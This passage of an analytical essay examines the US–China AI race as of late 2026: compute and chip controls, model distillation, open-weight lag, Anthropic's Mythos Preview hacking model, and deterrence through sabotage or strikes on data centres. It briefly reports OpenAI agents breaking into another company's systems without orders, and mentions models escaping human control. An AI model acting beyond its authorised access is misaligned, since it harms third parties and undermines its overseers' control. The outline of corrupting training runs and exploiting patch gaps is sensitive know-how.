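Amodei thinks democracies could misuse AI too. His January essay, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, says they must never use it for mass surveillance of their own citizens or propaganda aimed at them. He worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", because a ruler with an army of machines would not need soldiers willing to obey. He also wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. That would be hard to reconcile with reassuring China, because Chinese officials could read the essay as a clear statement of American intentions.

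Within weeks, the American defence department was demanding that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026 the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and other AI companies were ready to take its place. Anthropic can make promises only about its own conduct, but the lead it argues for would belong largely to the American government.

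The older cases are encouraging about the risk of a great war, since Truman and Eisenhower refused to attack the Soviet Union when they had their best chance. They are less encouraging about smaller uses of force and about spying. Precision weapons made a few American bombing campaigns possible, and the United States used its lead in codebreaking to spy on its NATO allies for decades. A Chinese government would probably not expect the leader to invade, but it might well expect constant hacking, interference and pressure on its neighbours.

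Bauschard raises a harder problem. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey the government that owns it. The older cases did not raise this question of control, since a bomb, for example, could not choose its own target. If the leading country cannot control its best models, its lead is partly a danger to itself, which is why both Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead large enough to let it slow down.

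People disagree about how much time that would take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) thinks that many years are necessary. He concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, because the American lead is nowhere near that long. Even Amodei's estimate would require a lead several times as long as the current one.

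### Could the lead grow by itself?

In the earlier cases, every lead over a determined great power shrank. Those who expect AI to be different have a serious reason, which is that AI models, unlike battleships, can help design their successors. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods and models, and that those models then run the next experiments.

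This could matter even if China's lag in months never grew. METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models lag closed ones, which their makers keep on their own servers, by about 4.4 months, and that the doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months. The table applies the same lag to shorter doubling times.

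| Doubling time | Leader's advantage in task length, with a lag of 4.4 months |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 4.6 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |

This part of Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive is sound. But the advantage would last only while the leader was in the fast stretch and the follower was not, and the follower would enter it 4.4 months after the leader unless the leader had by then used its advantage to stop it. The bottom row also requires progress more than five times as fast as in Mozilla's figures, with no shortage of chips, electricity or laboratory time.

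Compute is the better reason to expect a growing lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor. Having 3.5 times the compute does not make research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack reckons that the extra compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5.

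At that rate, the American company would make nineteen months of progress while the Chinese one made ten, so a three-month lead would grow to twelve months. But American companies have had much more compute than Chinese ones for years, and the gap between their models has stayed at a few months. Either extra compute helps less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies are making up most of the difference in other ways.

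### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The hardest of these machines to replace use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chhabra (2025), who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

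The controls have clearly hurt China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese executives name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. A government could defeat the uranium embargo of the 1940s by mining very poor ore. The chip controls are harder to defeat because chipmaking, like building the F-22's engines, depends on knowledge that few firms have.

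But Chinese companies have found ways around the export controls. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. This is legal because the rules cover selling chips, not renting time on them. Washington has also loosened the rules. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

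Anthropic wants to close these gaps, and cites a study that estimates the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China, not much more than Parrack's nine. If a ratio of 9 to 1 has produced a lead of a few months, a ratio of 11 to 1 is unlikely to produce a two-year lead by itself. Anthropic can answer that it does not rely on chips alone, and that the full effect of the controls has yet to appear, since older chips wear out and each new generation of models needs more chips.

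### Copying

In distillation, engineers send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. The weaker model learns in weeks what the stronger model's makers needed experiments and expert labour to develop. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic also says that Chinese companies use American models as research assistants. If so, American AI is speeding up AI development in both countries.

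Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. Anthropic thinks a large part does, though it has an interest in saying so. Distillation cannot transfer abilities that never appear in the stronger model's outputs, and the company doing it still needs many chips. Chinese companies also publish new methods that American companies adopt.

A company can prevent distillation entirely by not selling its model, but it needs the sales to pay for the next one. Selling a model to hundreds of millions of customers exposes it to copying in a way that *Dreadnought* and the atomic bomb were not exposed. Models can also be stolen. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight by copying or stealing models, and writes that the leading companies are not on course to withstand a determined foreign government. Someone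 who stole a finished AI model could run it within days, whereas Soviet engineers needed four years to build the plants for a bomb even though Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow the design.

### The gap in December 2026

The best evidence of the lead comes from open-weight models, since anybody can download and test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day on which a closed model on public sale had matched it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did something similar for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

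| Ability | Best open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 3 | Raschka |
| General, December 2026, American models only | Ergo (Amazon) | 6 | Raschka |
| Length of task, September 2026 | several | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6 to 7 | Barry |

The three-month figure depends on when it is measured, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Of the Chinese models that Raschka lists, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three releases are too few to prove a trend, but they do not suggest that the lead is widening. Mozilla finds that the length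 of the tasks open-weight models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and such short trends seldom hold.

These figures probably understate the American lead. Companies test models for months before selling them, so the best unreleased American model may be well ahead of anything in the table, as Raschka acknowledges. Standard tests also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all models with one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was written. Once the leading models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer show how far ahead they are.

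Comparisons of open-weight models may also overstate the lead. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, and these comparisons leave out those models and anything the Chinese army has built. Nobody outside a few offices in each country knows the real gap between the best American and Chinese models.

Compute is easier to count, though the counts differ. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or about 7 to 1. Counting by location leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Each year the world adds about 2.5 times as much new capacity as the year before. At that pace, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would take nearly two and a half years to reach the leader's present total. That is why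 Parrack describes the American advantage as several years in compute and a few months in models.

Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research without losing its lead. If China put half of its compute into research and the Americans matched that amount, the United States would still have 17 times as much compute as China left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. The calculation works only if Americans can put that compute to use and China does not get the research results by copying them. Parrack also treats American compute as one stock, although it belongs to rival companies and antitrust law limits how far they can cooperate. Beijing could order its companies to pool theirs.

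Some critics call the talk of a race with China a new "missile gap", like the imaginary one that Khrushchev's boasts encouraged. The comparison fits claims about the future better than claims about the present, because anyone can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same tests as its American competitors. The claim that China will overtake the United States by 2028 unless Congress acts is a forecast of a rival's future production, like McKenna's 1909 forecast of German battleships. So is the claim that Congress can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be four to eight times the present one.

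### Mythos Preview: a monopoly of a few weeks

For a short time in 2026, one American company had an ability that no rival was known to have. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into an attack without human help. Anthropic kept the model off general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before anyone else found them.

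Anthropic reported in May that Firefox had fixed more security bugs in the previous month than in all of 2025. It also quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst, who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had it first and could have used it against American infrastructure. The analyst's alarm is evidence that a lead in AI can frighten a rival, but there is no public sign that the lead made Beijing more cautious or that Washington tried to obtain anything with it.

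Anthropic's monopoly ended within the month. By the end of April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview at the institute's hacking tasks. The American monopoly lasted longer. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by August. In October, by Barry's measure, it was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been in March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

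*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes what that meant in practice. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong and attack people who do not have the update yet. GLM-5.3 used this method to produce attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per version, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. This is easier than finding flaws that nobody has noticed, so GLM-5.3 had not necessarily caught up with Mythos Preview. But it had some of the skills that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to sell seven months earlier, and anyone could download it.

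The episode supports Anthropic on one point, that even a lead of a few months can be valuable if the leader has a use for it. Here it gave time for defence, and a year would have been better still, because many organisations are slow to install updates, as the victims of WannaCry were in 2017. The episode fits less well with the idea of using a lead to hold a rival down. Once the partners repaired a flaw, American hackers could no longer use it either, and the updated browser also protects users in China.

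## Would an AI lead provoke sabotage or attack?

Anthropic used its brief monopoly with Mythos Preview for defence, which gave no rival a reason to attack. A lead that looked likely to become permanent would be more alarming. Some American strategists expect China to sabotage an American AI project before it gains such a lead, and expect the United States to do the same to a Chinese one.

The years of the atomic monopoly offer little guidance. Klaus Fuchs was inside Los Alamos from 1944, and Soviet intelligence used him to copy the bomb rather than sabotage it. Soviet bombers could not have reached the laboratory and returned. Today both countries can hack the other's computers and use missiles to hit its data centres, where companies train and run AI models.

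### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

Some argue that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, and that if it lost control of the machine, the others would suffer too. On this view, rivals lose either way, so they cannot let the project finish. They can stop it fairly easily, because advanced AI needs enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and a small number of people with rare skills. A government that expects sabotage will therefore see little point in trying for a monopoly.

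Ordinary AI products would not set off an attack. The trigger would be a bid for dominance, above all a project in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human help. The rival would then climb a ladder:

1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the project in secret. A hacker or a bribed employee might corrupt a training run so that the model turns out worse, and its makers might blame their own mistakes.
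3. It openly uses hackers to shut down data centres or their power supply.
4. It bombs the data centres or the power stations.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They think it could be stable because wrecking a project is much easier than building one, so neither side could expect to win a race. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI work is not a bid for dominance.

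The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear weapons deter because the punishment is so terrible that no government has wanted to test the threat. Secret sabotage is less risky, so governments might do it often, and each attack would be a small act of preventive war.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, had reached a gloomier conclusion a few months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). For the sake of argument, they accept race advocates' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. They then ask what a rival would do.

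An AI lead would be decisive only if AI improved too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also removed their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that saw a rival pursuing such a lead would regard it as a threat to its existence. It might gamble that a limited attack, by hackers or with conventional weapons, would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Chinese and Russian leaders a clear reason to worry.

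They see three conditions under which a state could race without much risk of attack:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption behind the race.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals think they can win, which requires a close contest that the leader might lose.

The last condition roughly fits December 2026. The best Chinese models are about three months behind the best American ones on sale, so China's government can hope to catch up. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic wants, would remove that hope. If AI is decisive, the policy that most strengthens the United States is also the most likely to provoke an attack. A long lead is safer if AI is not decisive, but it is then worth much less than its advocates claim.

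Anthropic could fairly answer that some advantages, such as better defences against hackers and faster economic growth, are worth having and do not threaten China's survival. Katzke and Futerman allow for this because they distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. Their criticism applies to Aschenbrenner's argument much more than to a modest case for staying ahead.

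Katzke and Futerman also think the two governments could escape the trap. They see the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, reliable inspection would be enough to stop the race, and they expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

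Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspectors could do this, in a collection that RAND published with Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. American companies would be as reluctant to open their models as Stalin was to open Soviet uranium mines to foreigners in 1946.

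### Would sabotage work?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work, because a government would struggle to see how far its rival had got and could not be confident that an attack would stop the project. Delaney's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* split the case for sabotage into three claims and assessed the grounds for each.

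*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, makes similar objections. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that no government is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war over a rival's research, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

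If China were three months behind, an attack would have to delay American companies by more than three months, without delaying Chinese ones, for China to take the lead. Chinese companies learn from American models, so an attack that shut those models down would slow China as well. A longer lead would give China more reason to attack, but the attack would have to do more damage. The target may also speed up after an attack. Two days after the explosion at Natanz, for example, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

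David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, looked for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence. A threat deters only if the other side knows which act will trigger it and believes it will be carried out, and if the threatening state can see the act. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed the missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy could name exactly what he wanted removed. AI progress is harder to observe, because companies test their best models for months before anyone outside sees them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not arrive in a single event, and that others may not be able to observe its arrival.

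These objections count most against the top of the ladder. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks cyberattacks on an AGI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Governments already break into each other's networks without going to war. Secret sabotage is therefore quite likely if the lead starts to frighten a rival, but it would probably only delay the project.

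### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* depends on AI being able to stop nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why states fight preventive wars, thinks it almost certainly could not. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that a threatened state has too many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own.

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation has to find and destroy every weapon that could be fired back. Suppose it faces missiles on lorries and has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

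| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each missile would still more likely than not leave at least one of 100 intact, and one missile can destroy a city. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they are not. A breakthrough in tracking might expose every launcher at once, making the attacker's odds better than those in the table, and a software fault might spoil the whole attack. Fearon's main point is that nobody could know in advance how well the attack would work, because no one can rehearse it on a real enemy.

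The defender can also make its forces harder to find or disable by adding decoys, moving launchers at random, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and sending orders with codes printed on paper. If AI could find submarines at sea, China could put them in Lake Qinghai, where American ships cannot hunt them. Missile defence has similar limits. Russia, worried about American defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel under them. A desperate government could even smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

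Fearon writes that as long as both sides can retaliate, a crisis between them works like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The winner is often the side that cares more. Chinese leaders probably care more about Taiwan than Americans do, so a better AI model might not help Washington much there.

Fearon's argument is stronger for Russia, with its huge arsenal, than for China, and it assumes that the defender has time to react. If weapons research sped up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, a defender with a slow bureaucracy could be vulnerable for a while, though the attacker would also need time to build sensors and missiles. Karl Mueller of RAND raises a more serious problem in the same collection. Leaders act on what they believe, so if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, they might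 attack even if Fearon were right.

### What Chinese researchers fear

Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in November 2026 and found this fear in many of them. Military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and hit Chinese missiles faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

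None of this requires superintelligence. The researchers worry about AI that sorts satellite images and speeds up staff work, and armed forces already use AI this way. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, much as Chinese officers drew lessons from the 1991 Gulf War.

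So far China has responded by building more missiles and spreading them out. It has about 620 nuclear warheads, and forecasters widely expect about 1,000 by 2030. It has built some 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. The United States has around 1,800 warheads deployed. Aiming two at each silo would take 640 of them, before counting any needed for submarines or lorry-mounted missiles. Chinese researchers are also testing AI to help China's missiles get past defences.

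AI cannot be the whole reason for this build-up. China began digging the silos before the current generation of AI models appeared, and it had worried for years about American missile defences and precision weapons. Military researchers everywhere also have an interest in describing serious threats, and their papers are not government policy. But Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told the Times that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing, and Stokes told the paper that the American lead in chips adds to the worry.

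A larger and better hidden arsenal should make China feel safer, as Fearon expects. The danger is in the years before it is ready, like the "danger zone" that Tirpitz wanted the German navy to get through quietly. American officials have reported that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before it lands. That would protect the missiles, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

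There is much less evidence that Beijing fears an American superintelligence, and a government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war to prevent it. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up China's list of priorities but does not dominate its AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

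### Which side would strike first?

In the 1940s the proposals to attack came from the United States, which was ahead, because it expected to lose its advantage. The Soviet Union was behind but expected its position to improve. If an AI lead grows by itself, the follower would be the one getting weaker, and the model of preventive war would apply to China.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND work through three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely in all of them. But they think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

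The argument is plausible. A state that already had AGI would know its value and might be strong enough to attack successfully, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger country on the basis of a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, an American government that built AGI first could face the choice Truman and Eisenhower faced, whether to attack a rival before losing its lead.

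Americans are already discussing attacks as a response to a Chinese lead in AI, as well as a possible Chinese response to an American lead. CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how to halt a Chinese AGI project. Stokes considers bombing in the scenario where China gets ahead, and Wilkins quotes him as saying, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

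The strongest reason to expect restraint is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not hit American cities in 1948, while China can now. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had only a few bombs, but neither attacked. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

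They also give the best reason for doubt, which is that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Those missiles changed the military balance much less than superintelligence might. They think an attack would be especially likely if it became obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, concluded from the RAND work that people who warn governments about superintelligence may make war more likely, because the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe in powerful AI. Keeping governments ignorant would leave them unprepared for AI's other dangers, and it would be hard to do when the chief executives of AI companies make the same warnings in public.

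### Taiwan, guesswork and accidents

Bombing worked best against nuclear programmes that relied on a single plant, as Syria's did. American AI relies on many data centres, but a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If a war destroyed the Taiwanese plants, the United States would probably lose more AI chips than China would, because export controls already keep most of the best ones out of China. Existing data centres would keep running, so the American lead would stop growing but would not disappear.

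China has much older reasons to want Taiwan. Its own industries also need Taiwanese chips, so the plants may restrain Beijing as well as tempt it. Rendall and colleagues conclude more modestly that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The naval race before 1914 similarly worsened a quarrel that had other causes.

War is also more likely when it is hard to judge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot count AI the way they count aircraft and missiles. Two countries might go to war, each expecting to win, and one might not know that the other's hackers had already broken into its systems. In 1909 Britain built extra battleships because it misjudged German shipyards, and a frightened government that misjudged a rival's AI could do something worse.

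Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that this uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because each side would know where it stood. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Brundage has the stronger case, since a race gives both sides more reason to hide what they are doing.

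A government might also mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 without orders, and something similar could happen to a Chinese power grid. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed that the United States and China let only people order cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Existing hotlines have a poor record. AsiaOne recalls that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

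People can make such mistakes with ordinary AI tools. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle's title probably exaggerates how close this came to war, but China would have had good reason to be angry about an interception.

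*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for trouble whichever way the race goes, by making its AI systems more resilient and learning to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could quickly repair its data centres would have less reason to panic over sabotage. But if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that fear of sabotage discourages racing, such a country would also feel freer to race, which might frighten its rival more than the lead itself.
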